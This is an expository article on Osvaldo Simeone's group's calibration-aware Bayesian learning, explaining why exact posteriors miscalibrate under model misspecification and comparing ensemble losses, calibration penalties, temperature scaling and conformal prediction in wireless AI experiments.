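# Osvaldo Simeone's calibration-aware Bayesian learning and the limits of standard Bayesian posteriors

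## Why an exact Bayesian posterior can still be miscalibrated

Calibration-aware Bayesian learning is a way of training neural networks so that their confidence in a prediction matches how often such predictions are right. Jiayi Huang, Sangwoo Park and Osvaldo Simeone introduced it in 2023 for Bayesian neural networks, which use a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed value for each weight. Their motivation was that ordinary Bayesian learning gives reliable confidence levels only when the assumed model is close to the process that produced the data.

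Simeone is co-director of the Intelligent Networked Systems Institute at Northeastern University London, where he is also a professor of information engineering. He worked at King's College London from 2017 to 2025. His research covers information theory, wireless communications and machine learning.

### Calibration and the posterior

A classifier takes an input $x$ and assigns a probability to every possible label $y$. Its decision $\hat y$ is the label with the highest probability, and that highest probability, $r$, is its confidence. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, a doctoral thesis that Simeone supervised, defines perfect calibration by the condition

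$$\Pr[\,y=\hat y \mid r\,]=r \quad \text{for every } r \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

When a classifier is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the decisions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct. A classifier whose accuracy is lower than its confidence is overconfident. A classifier can be calibrated without being accurate. For example, with ten equally common labels, a classifier that ignores its input and gives each label a probability of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but right one time in ten.

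The usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ test examples into $M$ bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Standard training picks the single parameter vector $\theta$ that fits the training data $D$ best. With limited data many other vectors fit almost as well, and discarding them hides the epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about the right parameters that comes from having too few examples. Bayesian learning keeps all of them. It starts from a prior $p(\theta)$ and a likelihood $p(y\mid x,\theta)$, the probability that parameters $\theta$ give to label $y$, and Bayes' rule turns these into the posterior

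$$p(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_{(x,y)\in D}p(y\mid x,\theta).$$

The same distribution is the solution of an optimization problem. For any distribution $q(\theta)$, the free energy is

$$F(q)=\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}[L(\theta)]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr),$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the training loss and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. Take $L$ to be the summed log-loss, $-\sum\log p(y\mid x,\theta)$, and set $\beta=1$. The free energy then equals the divergence of $q$ from the posterior plus a constant, so its unrestricted minimizer is the posterior itself. Other values of $\beta$ give a posterior in which the likelihood carries the exponent $\eta=1/\beta$. This exponent, the learning rate, controls how strongly data update the prior.

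No computer can carry out that minimization over all distributions for a neural network. Variational inference therefore restricts $q$ to a simple family, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, and minimizes the free energy within it. Whichever way the distribution comes about, the ensemble prediction averages over it:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}[\,p(y\mid x,\theta)\,].$$

In practice this means drawing a handful of networks from $q$ and averaging their outputs.

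### The guarantee under a correct model

Suppose $\theta$ is drawn from the assumed prior, and the training data and test label from the assumed likelihood with that $\theta$. The exact ensemble prediction is then the true conditional probability of $y$ given everything observed. Whenever the confidence is $r$, the decision is correct with probability $r$, so the share of correct decisions among all such cases is also $r$, which is the definition of calibration. This share is an average over draws of $\theta$ and the training set as well as test inputs, so the confidence can still be off on one particular problem with few examples.

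In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid proved a calibration result for forecasts made in sequence, such as a daily probability of rain. The result applies to any set of days selected by a rule that uses only what the forecaster knew the day before. If the set grows without end, the difference between the proportion of rainy days in it and the average forecast probability goes to zero, with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution.

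The theorem describes only what a consistent Bayesian expects, and Dawid regarded it as an embarrassment for the theory. A forecaster who finds that 80% of temperatures have exceeded his stated medians must dismiss that evidence to remain consistent. To be calibrated in fact, he needs a model that includes the true distribution, data that can identify the model's parameters, and a prior that does not rule out the truth. His forecasts then approach the true probabilities, and if calibration still fails, "the whole model is discredited". No choice of prior removes the need for these conditions, since Oakes (1985) proved that self-calibrating priors, as Dawid defined them, do not exist.

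### Two wrong hypotheses

A made-up example shows what happens when the condition fails. The input $x$ is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the label $y$ is also 0 or 1. Under hypothesis A, $y$ equals $x$ with probability 0.95, and under hypothesis B, with probability 0.05. Each hypothesis has prior probability one half, and both are wrong, because $y$ actually equals $x$ 70% of the time.

After $n$ examples of which $k$ match, the posterior odds of A against B are

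$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.05}\right)^{k-(n-k)}=19^{\,2k-n}.$$

Ten examples with seven matches give odds of 130,321 to 1 in favor of A, and a hundred examples with seventy matches give about $10^{51}$ to 1. The posterior concentrates on A because A is the less wrong of the two, so the ensemble, like A, predicts with confidence 0.95 that the label equals the input. Accuracy is 0.70. Every test example falls in the same bin, so the ECE is 0.25, and more data does not reduce it.

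Bayes' rule is applied exactly here, and the test data follow the same distribution as the training data. Putting weight 13/18 on A and 5/18 on B would give a calibrated ensemble prediction of exactly 0.70, with an average log-loss of 0.61, compared with 0.93 for the posterior's limit. Even the untrained prior, which predicts 0.5 for everything, has a log-loss of 0.69, so updating on the data made the prediction worse by this measure.

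Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, explains why the posterior does not converge to the better mixture. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a minimizer of the average loss of the individual models, but predictive performance depends on the loss of their averaged prediction. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss is never smaller than the loss of the average, and it can be much larger. In the coin example, the individual losses under the 13/18 mixture average 1.26, which is higher than A's 0.93, although the mixture's own prediction has a loss of only 0.61. The average individual loss is linear in the weights, so putting all the weight on a single best model always minimizes it. Concentrating on one model is harmless when the model class contains the truth. When the class does not, it is still harmless if no mixture beats the best single model, a condition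 that Masegosa proves is necessary and sufficient in the limit.

*Robust Bayesian Learning for Reliable Wireless AI*, by Zecchin, Park, Simeone and colleagues, illustrates the same point by estimating the distribution of a channel gain, the factor by which a radio link scales a signal. The true density mixes two Gaussians, 70% centred at 0.5 and 30% at 0.8, which may correspond to links with and without a clear line of sight. The assumed model is a single Gaussian of fixed width with an unknown centre $\theta$. No $\theta$ makes the model's density equal to the true one, which is the paper's definition of misspecification.

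With five data points, the standard Bayesian prediction is wider than the best single fit but still has one peak. This is because the prior is Gaussian too, and averaging Gaussians of equal width over a Gaussian distribution of centres always produces one Gaussian. The extra width reflects uncertainty about $\theta$ and shrinks as data arrive, but the prediction keeps the wrong shape, a single bell curve. The example concerns the shape of a density and does not involve ECE, so it illustrates the mechanism without measuring its effect on a classifier's calibration.

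### Three causes of failure

A Bayesian neural network can be miscalibrated for three reasons, each with a different remedy. One is a wrong model, which more data will not fix. The model may be wrong because its designers don't know how the data arise or because computing power is limited. Zecchin and colleagues give the example of small networks built for devices at the edge of a wireless network, which cannot represent the relation they have to learn. A badly chosen prior also counts as a wrong model, though its influence usually fades as the training set grows.

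A wrong model can also have a low ECE. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who treats a sequence of zeros and ones as independent trials when each outcome depends on the one before. The forecasts converge to the overall frequency of ones, so they look calibrated over the whole sequence, but they are miscalibrated on the trials that follow a one.

Approximate inference is the second cause. Independent Gaussians describe a posterior with one peak and no correlations between weights, but a network's true posterior has neither property. In this case, the model may be adequate, and more computation helps. Huang lists the variational family's limited expressiveness, along with misspecified priors and likelihoods, among the factors that degrade calibration in practice.

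The third reason is that test data can differ from training data. Every argument above assumes that both follow the same distribution. Blurred photographs at test time violate this assumption, as do outliers in the training data, such as recordings corrupted by a transmitter that is later switched off. Zecchin and colleagues distinguish outliers from misspecification because better knowledge of the process or more computing power would not remove them from the data.

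Only the first cause applies in the coin example. In a real network, all three can contribute to miscalibration, and a high ECE alone isn't enough to tell which is responsible. Separating them requires a close approximation to the network's exact posterior, which two groups set out to compute.

### The dispute over tempered posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled posteriors at different temperatures. A temperature $T$ raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power $1/T$, so $T=1$ gives the standard Bayesian posterior. When $T$ is below 1, the posterior is called "cold" and is sharper, as if each example had occurred $1/T$ times.

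On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a 20-layer network predicted clearly better at temperatures below 0.1 than at $T=1$, which gives the Bayes posterior. Even $T=10^{-4}$ beat the Bayes posterior, which did worse than a single ordinarily trained network. Lowering the temperature improved accuracy, log-loss and ECE. On IMDB film reviews, the best temperatures were between roughly 0.01 and 0.2.

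Wenzel and colleagues then tested possible explanations. To check the sampler, they generated data from the assumed prior and a small network, so the guarantee for correct models applied and $T=1$ had to be optimal in expectation. Their method found its optimum there, which made bad sampling an unlikely explanation. The prior seemed a more likely cause. Networks drawn from the standard Gaussian prior assigned nearly all the CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, which is an implausible assumption about photographs. However, changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect, and they left the cause open.

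These results show that the standard posterior can be poor, but they do not show the failure in the coin example. There the exact posterior is already too sharp, and cooling would make it concentrate on A even faster. Statisticians who worry about misspecified models have mostly used temperatures above 1 instead, which slow the posterior's concentration. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) offers a way to reconcile the two approaches by tying the cold effect to misspecification only where the posterior also underfits, meaning that it matches even the training data too loosely.

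A year after the first experiments, much of the effect disappeared in tests by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), reported in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that simulates a particle moving over the posterior density and yields exact samples in the long run. They ran it on 512 specialised processors, and the CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. At $T=1$ the sampled ensemble beat both ordinary training and deep ensembles, which average separately trained networks, on accuracy and log-loss. They also reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues and traced the cold effect largely to data augmentation, the practice of adding flipped and cropped copies of the training images. Augmentation gives the network more evidence than the likelihood accounts for, and sharpening the posterior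 partly corrects for this.

Their calibration results are less favorable to exact inference. The sampled posterior had about the same ECE as approximations that need less computation, and variational inference was particularly well calibrated on CIFAR-100, the version with a hundred classes. The errors were small in absolute terms. In a shorter run on the film reviews, the Bayesian ensemble had an accuracy of 0.866 and an ECE of 0.029, far below the 0.25 in the coin example. Evidently, a large, flexible network can be wrong in the strict sense and still lose little calibration, at least on test data like the training data. The small models that concern Simeone's group have less room for this kind of error.

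When Izmailov and colleagues added noise, blur and similar damage to the CIFAR-10 test images, the sampled posterior was the worst of the methods they compared, and at high intensities a single ordinary network outperformed it. Cooling the posterior helped considerably. The third cause seems to be acting almost alone here, since the same posterior had done well on clean images.

### Repairing the model or adjusting the update

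Many Bayesians draw a different lesson from cold posteriors: if Bayes' rule gives poor predictions, the likelihood or the prior is wrong and needs repair, and the rule can stay. The most developed case for this comes from Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*. Benchmark images are curated, because their makers leave out ambiguous pictures. Suppose that $S$ people label each image and it enters the dataset only if they all agree. The probability of a unanimous label is the probability of one person giving it, raised to the power $S$:

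$$p(\text{all choose } y\mid x,\theta)=p(y\mid x,\theta)^S.$$

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to the power $S$. On this account, the cold posterior is close to the ordinary posterior of a better model, one that accounts for the curation.

Aitchison tested the theory's predictions. With about 50 human labels per CIFAR-10 image instead of one, the cold effect almost vanished. In a collection of galaxy images, cooling changed the test error by a factor of about three on a curated subset but by only about 20% on an uncurated one. The remaining 20% suggests that curation explains only part of the effect, and Aitchison allows for other causes, including model mismatch and biased sampling. A full correction would also require the discarded images, which are usually gone. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) examines the other half of the proposal, repairing the prior.

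When nobody knows the right model, one cannot repair the model but can still choose the learning rate $\eta$ from data. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, do this with held-out examples. They score each rate either by how well the resulting posterior predicts those examples one at a time or by how well it covers the best available parameter value, and the two goals can favour different rates. One alternative they cite, by Winter and colleagues (2026), matches the posterior's stated coverage to its actual coverage over repeated samples.

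Alexopoulos and Demiris (2025), in *On robust Bayesian causal inference*, tune the rate $\eta$ for a narrower purpose, estimating the effect of an intervention such as a tobacco control programme. Their score adds the squared error of the estimate to a penalty that grows with the width of its interval and with the size of any miss. When a Gaussian model is correct, with known variance and a flat prior, the expected score is minimised only at $\eta=1$, which is the standard Bayes' rule.

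Such tuning may do little for predictions once data are plentiful. Lee and colleagues report a 2025 result by McLatchie and co-authors showing that, as the training set grows, the predictions for any fixed rate converge to those of the best-fitting single model, so the rate hardly matters. Lee and colleagues respond that their own method is for training sets of limited size.

The coin example illustrates this result. Predictions stay calibrated if the odds stay at 13 to 5, which requires $\eta$ to be about $0.81/n$, or 0.008 for a hundred examples and 0.00008 for ten thousand. With any fixed $\eta$, however low, the posterior eventually concentrates on A as $n$ grows, and the ECE approaches 0.25. In the channel example, Zecchin and colleagues also tried $\eta = 0.1$. The posterior is still Gaussian for every choice of $\eta$, so changing $\eta$ cannot give the prediction a second peak, whereas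 training the ensemble directly can.

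## Changing the training objective, 2022 to 2023

Simeone's group tried two changes to the training objective of Bayesian neural networks. In 2022, with colleagues at the French research institute EURECOM, they replaced the average loss of the individual models with the loss of the ensemble. In 2023, Huang, Park and Simeone kept the average loss and added a penalty for miscalibration.

### Scoring the ensemble

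One argument for the free energy comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which uses a model's loss on the training data to bound its loss on new data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", because the bound holds with high probability. Zecchin, Park and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robust PAC^m* that the free energy bounds the loss of a single model drawn at random from $q$. The bound also holds for the ensemble, but it can be very loose under misspecification, for the reason Masegosa gave.

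Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2020), in *PAC^m-Bayes*, proposed scoring the average itself. Their objective draws $m$ models, averages the probabilities they give to the correct label, and takes the logarithm of that average. The version that Simeone's group uses is the $m$-sample free energy,

$$F_m(q)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m\sim q}\Bigl[-\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m p(y\mid x,\theta_i)\Bigr]+m\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p\bigr).$$

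With $m=1$ this is the ordinary free energy. Both groups write $1/\beta$ where this formula has $\beta$, so their $\beta$ is the exponent on the likelihood, and a small value gives the data less weight. Morningstar and colleagues also leave out the factor $m$ in front of the divergence.

Morningstar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the ensemble's loss on new data is at most their objective plus terms that do not depend on $q$. This justifies minimizing the objective, but the extra terms involve the unknown data distribution, so the theorem gives no numerical guarantee for a trained model. Switching from standard variational inference to this objective can take a single line of code.

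Morningstar and colleagues tested the new objective on regression problems with 10,000 training points and deliberately wrong models. When the model understated the noise, the divergence between the true and predicted distributions was 46.2 with the ordinary free energy and 0.2 with the new objective. When the data had two branches and the model's noise distribution had only one peak, the figures were 14.21 and 0.15. An earlier objective by Masegosa, which tightens Jensen's inequality with a variance term, reached 2.2 on the first problem and 11.57 on the second. In a harder task, predicting the bottom half of an image from the top half, the gains flattened or reversed as $m$ approached the batch size. The researchers suspect that noisy gradients or a looser bound caused this.

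In the coin example, where the posterior has a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.70, the new loss removes most of the error even for small $m$. With plenty of data, the divergence term has little effect, and one can compute the best weights directly. For $m=2$, they give the ensemble a confidence of 0.82. For $m=4$ and $m=10$, the confidence is about 0.69. As $m$ grows further, it approaches the calibrated value of 0.70, with weights of about 0.72 on hypothesis A and 0.28 on B.

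### Outliers and the radio test

Log-loss makes training sensitive to outliers, because an example's loss grows without limit as the probability of its label approaches zero. Scoring the ensemble can make matters worse, since it rewards a $q$ that reserves some models for every training point, including the bad ones. Zecchin and colleagues therefore combined the $m$-sample free energy with a bounded loss. For a label to which the ensemble gives probability $p$, the loss is

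$$\ell_t(p)=\frac{1-p^{\,1-t}}{1-t}.$$

The bounded loss approaches $-\log p$ as $t$ approaches 1, and for $t<1$ it never exceeds $1/(1-t)$, which is 3.33 at $t=0.7$. If the probability of a label falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, its log-loss doubles from 6.9 to 13.8, while the bounded loss at $t=0.7$ rises only from 2.9 to 3.3.

On clean data, the bounded loss encourages overconfidence. Expected log-loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, but the expected bounded loss is lowest when they are proportional to the true ones raised to the power $1/t$. With $t=0.7$ and two labels whose true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the bounded loss is lowest when the model gives the more likely label a probability of 0.77.

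In the group's wireless paper, Zecchin and colleagues tested the combination on a task in which a receiver must identify a radio signal's modulation scheme, the way the transmitter encodes bits in a wave. They used the digitally modulated signals from RadioML 2016.10A, a synthetic collection of 220,000 signals. They trained on 30% of the available samples and added an interfering signal to half of these. The test signals had no interference. The network, with 16,404 parameters, was one of the small edge-device models that the group expects to be misspecified.

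With $m=4$ draws in training and 10 in testing, ECE was lowest at $t=0.7$, where it was a fifth of the ECE of conventional Bayesian learning. A suitable choice of $m$ and $t$ also raised accuracy by 5%.

These gains are large, but it is unclear how much the ensemble loss contributes, because the test combines a small model with contaminated data. The ordinary network was underconfident on the clean test signals, as expected after training on so many ambiguous ones. A loss that encourages overconfidence would offset this, so part of the improvement may come from two errors cancelling. The Bayesian baseline is also unusual because it is a heavily tempered posterior. The paper sets its $\beta$ to 0.01, which by the paper's formula raises the likelihood to that power.

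A second experiment in the same paper isolates misspecification better. The task was to locate a device from the signal strengths that fixed stations received. The training data had no outliers, and the model's noise had a single peak. With ordinary log-loss, raising $m$ from 1 to 10 reduced the test loss from 1.70 to −1.59 on a rural dataset and from 4.86 to 1.44 on one of two indoor datasets. On the other indoor dataset, the test loss fell from 4.33 to 2.17, with a spread of about 2 on each figure. Log-loss can be negative here because the model predicts a density. For one rural test signal, the ensemble correctly indicated two areas where the device might be. When Zecchin and colleagues replaced some training locations with random ones, the ensemble trained with log-loss deteriorated especially badly, and lowering $t$ to 0.96 restored good performance.

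### Adding a calibration penalty

Neither of these objectives measures calibration. Huang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Calibration-Aware Bayesian Learning*, put it into the objective directly. Their calibration-aware Bayesian neural network (CA-BNN) minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\bigl[L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{E}(\theta)\bigr]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{E}(\theta)$ estimates the calibration error of the single network $\theta$ on the training data and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives an ordinary Bayesian neural network. The idea is that the divergence from the prior preserves epistemic uncertainty, while the penalty corrects errors that come from a wrong model or from approximate inference.

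The ECE itself cannot serve as the penalty, because it jumps whenever an example moves to another bin or a decision changes, and gradient descent needs a smooth function. Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings*, had solved this problem for ordinary networks. Let $r_i$ be the confidence on example $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the decision is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Their penalty compares every pair of the $n$ examples:

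$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{unweighted}}=\Bigl(\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-r_i)(c_j-r_j)\,\kappa(r_i,r_j)\Bigr)^{1/2},\qquad \kappa(a,b)=e^{-|a-b|/0.4}.$$

The kernel $\kappa$ is close to 1 for examples with similar confidence, so it acts as a soft bin. At similar confidence, errors in the same direction add up and opposite errors cancel. Kumar and colleagues proved that this quantity, computed over the whole data distribution, is zero only for a perfectly calibrated classifier.

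In practice they preferred a weighted version. A network makes fewer mistakes on its training data than on test data, so they gave the $n_0$ wrong decisions the same total weight as the $n_1$ correct ones:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{weighted}}=\Bigl(\sum_{i,j}e_i\,e_j\,\kappa(r_i,r_j)\Bigr)^{1/2},\qquad e_i=\begin{cases}(1-r_i)/n_1 & \text{if decision } i \text{ is correct},\\ -r_i/n_0 & \text{if it is wrong}.\end{cases}$$

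Huang and colleagues use the weighted version, with one refinement. A small change in the weights usually leaves the decision as it was, so $c_i$ has no useful gradient, and Kumar and colleagues simply treated the decision as fixed. Huang and colleagues replace both scores with smooth approximations. The smoothed confidence is an average of all the label probabilities that gives nearly all its weight to the largest:

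$$\hat r_i=\sum_y p(y\mid x_i,\theta)\,\frac{e^{p(y\mid x_i,\theta)/\tau_r}}{\sum_{y'}e^{p(y'\mid x_i,\theta)/\tau_r}}.$$

The smoothed correctness score uses the rank of the true label $y_i$ among all labels:

$$\hat c_i=\max\bigl(0,\,2-\hat R_i\bigr),\qquad \hat R_i=1+\sum_{y'\neq y_i}\frac{1}{1+e^{[p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)-p(y'\mid x_i,\theta)]/\tau_c}}.$$

When the true label has the highest probability by a clear margin, its rank and $\hat c_i$ are both about 1. When another label is clearly ahead, the true label's rank is at least about 2 and $\hat c_i$ is about 0. The constants $\tau_r$ and $\tau_c$ control the smoothing, and both scores approach their exact values as the constants shrink.

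The distribution $q$ has a mean $\mu$ and a log standard deviation $\rho$ for each weight. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a small batch of training examples.
2. Draw $R$ vectors $\epsilon_r$ of standard Gaussian noise and form $R$ networks, $\theta_r=\mu+e^{\rho}\epsilon_r$. Written this way, each network is a differentiable function of $\mu$ and $\rho$.
3. For each network, compute the gradient of the log-loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty on the batch, and average over the $R$ networks.
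4. Add the gradient of the divergence term, scaled by the batch's share of the training set, and update $\mu$ and $\rho$.

The penalty compares pairs of examples, so its value on a batch only approximates its value on the full training set. Kumar and colleagues found that batches of about 100 examples were enough, and that the penalty increased the training time of ordinary networks by no more than 10%.

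### The 2023 experiments

Huang and colleagues compared ordinary and Bayesian training, each with and without the penalty. The first dataset was 20 Newsgroups, a collection of news articles in 20 categories, which they classified with a convolutional network. For the ordinary network, the smoothed scores gave a lower ECE than the original penalty without affecting accuracy. Huang later called this improvement modest, and the main experiments in the thesis used the unsmoothed scores so that the results would be comparable with earlier work.

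Without the penalty, the Bayesian network already had a lower ECE than the ordinary one. Raising $\lambda$ lowered the ECE of both networks with little loss of accuracy over the range tested. CA-BNN's ECE was more than 2% (presumably percentage points) below that of the ordinary network with the same penalty.

On CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned a pre-trained 18-layer network for three passes over the data. CA-BNN again had the lowest ECE of the four methods, and the penalty lowered ECE in both Bayesian and ordinary training. They set $\lambda$ to 18 for CA-BNN and 20 for the ordinary network after a partial search on the training set, where a network's calibration can differ considerably from its calibration on new data.

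The comparison supports the practical claim that the penalty improves a typical variational network, but it is weaker evidence about exact Bayesian inference. Here $\beta$ multiplies the divergence, and it was 0.00001 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on 20 Newsgroups. If the loss is a sum over examples, as in the paper's formula, the likelihood is raised to the power of 100,000 on CIFAR-10, where the prior has almost no influence, and 10 on 20 Newsgroups. These baselines are cold posteriors, whereas the baseline in the radio test was a warm one.

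### Calibrated members and a calibrated ensemble

CA-BNN averages the calibration errors of single networks, but the ensemble makes the prediction. The $m$-sample free energy removes this same mismatch from the log-loss. In the coin example, confidence is always the same, so the unweighted penalty is the gap between accuracy and confidence. This gap is 0.25 for hypothesis A, which is right 70% of the time, and 0.65 for B, which is right 30% of the time. The average penalty is therefore lowest when $q$ puts all its weight on A. The mixture that gives a calibrated 0.70 has an average penalty of 0.36, so raising $\lambda$ moves $q$ further from that mixture.

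The weighted penalty behaves differently. When every confidence equals $r$, and there are both correct and wrong decisions, it reduces to

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{weighted}}=\bigl|\,r-(1-r)\,\bigr|=|2r-1|.$$

The penalty no longer depends on accuracy. A and B both receive a penalty of 0.90, so it has no effect on the choice between them. Computing the penalty on the ensemble would not help either, because a calibrated confidence of 0.70 would receive a penalty of 0.40, while a confidence of 0.5 would receive none, regardless of accuracy. Giving correct and wrong decisions equal weight amounts to assuming an accuracy of one half, and the proof linking a zero penalty to perfect calibration no longer applies.

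Even so, the weighted version worked much better in most of the tests by Kumar and colleagues. On 20 Newsgroups, the ECE was 16.5% with ordinary training, 15.8% with the unweighted penalty and 6.5% with the weighted one. On CIFAR-10 with a 50-layer network, the three figures were 4.3%, 3.2% and 1.2%. The weighted penalty probably helped because these networks were overconfident and it steadily pushed their confidence down, while the log-loss counteracted that push. How far confidence falls depends on $\lambda$, so it matters how $\lambda$ is chosen.

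Unlike A and B, a real network can lower its own confidence by shrinking the weights of its last layer, so the penalty can improve an ensemble by changing its members. If the networks drawn from $q$ nearly agree, calibrating each one almost calibrates their average. If they disagree, the average is less confident than its members and usually at least as accurate, so perfectly calibrated members would make an underconfident ensemble. The mismatch therefore matters most when epistemic uncertainty is large, which is when Bayesian averaging can help most.

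Applying the unweighted penalty to the averaged prediction would remove the mismatch in the coin example, where the penalty is zero at exactly 0.70. The code would need only a small change, since the training loop already allows for $R$ networks per step. But $R$ would have to be greater than 1, and Huang's later image experiments drew only one network per step in training and 20 in testing.

### Penalties on data the network has already fitted

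A large network can eventually classify nearly all its training examples correctly. If it classifies all of them correctly, every $c_i$ is 1, and the unweighted penalty is smallest when every confidence is also 1. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that at 100% training accuracy their penalty "aligns perfectly with NLL and cannot prevent over-fitting", where NLL is the log-loss. Equal weighting does not solve this, because it needs some wrong decisions to weight.

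One response is to split the training set in two and compute the log-loss on one part and the penalty on the other. Huang describes this option and credits it to *ESD* (Yoon, Tee and colleagues, 2023). The split leaves the network fewer examples to learn the task from, a real drawback in the small-data settings that motivate Bayesian learning. The labels in the second part also still influence the weights through the penalty, so that part is not fully held out. CA-BNN uses the same data for both terms.

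### The missing comparison with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a much simpler way to correct confidence. After training, it divides the scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities by a single number, fitted on held-out labelled data. This leaves every decision of a single network unchanged, and it has nothing to do with the temperature of a posterior. Huang and colleagues did not include it in their 2023 experiments, but Kumar and colleagues had compared it with their weighted penalty on ordinary networks. Some of their ECE values were:

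| Dataset | Ordinary training | Weighted penalty | Temperature scaling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (50 layers) | 4.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (32 layers) | 19.6% | 6.9% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 16.5% | 6.5% | 15.8% | 6.2% |
| IMDB film reviews | 4.9% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Temperature scaling alone had a lower ECE than the penalty alone in seven of the ten cases where both were tested. The clearest exception was 20 Newsgroups, one of the two datasets in the CA-BNN paper, because scaling made an overconfident network underconfident. On CIFAR-10, the other dataset, scaling matched the penalty without any change to training. A Bayesian network with temperature scaling might therefore come close to CA-BNN on CIFAR-10, and the 2023 experiments do not rule this out.

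The best argument for the penalty is that it keeps more high-confidence predictions than temperature scaling does, a difference that expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't measure. With a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling left 40% of test images with a confidence above 0.99, and 99.6% of those predictions were correct. The penalty left 72% of images above that threshold, and 99.7% of those predictions were correct. In medical screening, for instance, each additional case a model can decide with high confidence saves a manual check.

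## Conformal guarantees compared with Bayesian confidence, 2022 to 2026

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single decision, and uses held-out labelled data to guarantee that the set for a new input contains the true label with a chosen probability, even if the underlying model is wrong. A calibration penalty can lower a network's ECE, but it comes with no guarantee for new data. Simeone's group began applying conformal prediction to wireless communications in 2022, alongside its work on Bayesian learning.

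### How split conformal prediction works

The simplest version splits the labelled data into a training part and a held-out part of $n$ examples. The designer picks an error rate $\alpha$, such as 0.1 for a coverage of 90%, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Train a model on the training part only.
2. Choose a score that is high when a label fits an input badly. The usual choice is the log-loss, $s(x,y)=-\log p(y\mid x)$.
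3. Compute the score of the true label for every held-out example, and sort the $n$ scores.
4. Set the threshold $q$ to the $k$-th smallest score, where $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$. If $k$ is larger than $n$, the threshold is infinite.
5. For a new input $x$, output the set $\Gamma(x)$ of all labels whose score is at most $q$.

The resulting sets satisfy

$$\Pr[\,y\in\Gamma(x)\,]\ge 1-\alpha.$$

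The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the held-out examples and the test example does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. The score of the true test label is then equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. When it is, the score is at most $q$ and the true label is in the set. The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the model. With a 90% target and fewer than nine held-out examples, the threshold is infinite and every set contains every label.

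In the coin example, the posterior has concentrated on hypothesis A, which gives a probability of 0.95 to a label that is right 70% of the time. The score is 0.05 when the label equals the input and 3.00 when it does not. Suppose 69 of 99 held-out examples have the low score and 30 have the high one. For a 90% target, $k$ is 90 and the threshold is 3.00, so every set contains both labels, which gives 100% coverage but no information. For a 60% target, $k$ is 60 and the threshold is 0.05, so each set contains one label, and 70% of the sets contain the correct label.

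Without the held-out data, one might take the smallest set of labels whose total probability under the model is at least 0.9. That set would contain one label and include the true label 70% of the time instead of 90%. The conformal step prevents this error but does not make the model more informative.

### The 2022 wireless experiments

Cohen, Park and colleagues compared the two kinds of set in *Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction* (2022), with a target of 90%. In their first task, a receiver learned from a few known symbols, called pilots, to identify which of eight symbols a transmitter with imperfect hardware had sent. The researchers trained an ordinary network and a Bayesian ensemble of 20 networks, which they sampled by adding noise to gradient descent, and averaged the results over 50 channels.

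With few pilots, the sets built from confidence fell short of the 90% coverage target for both the ordinary network and the Bayesian ensemble. All the conformal sets reached the target but were larger, and they shrank as the number of pilots grew. Sets based on the Bayesian ensemble's scores were generally smaller than those based on the ordinary network's. The ensemble approximated the posterior with deliberately reduced noise, so the experiment does not show how the exact posterior would have performed.

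The second task was to identify which of 24 modulation schemes a signal used, with 4,800 labelled examples. Over 32 runs, the confidence-based sets missed the coverage target on average, and their coverage varied widely between runs. The conformal sets met the target, and their coverage varied less.

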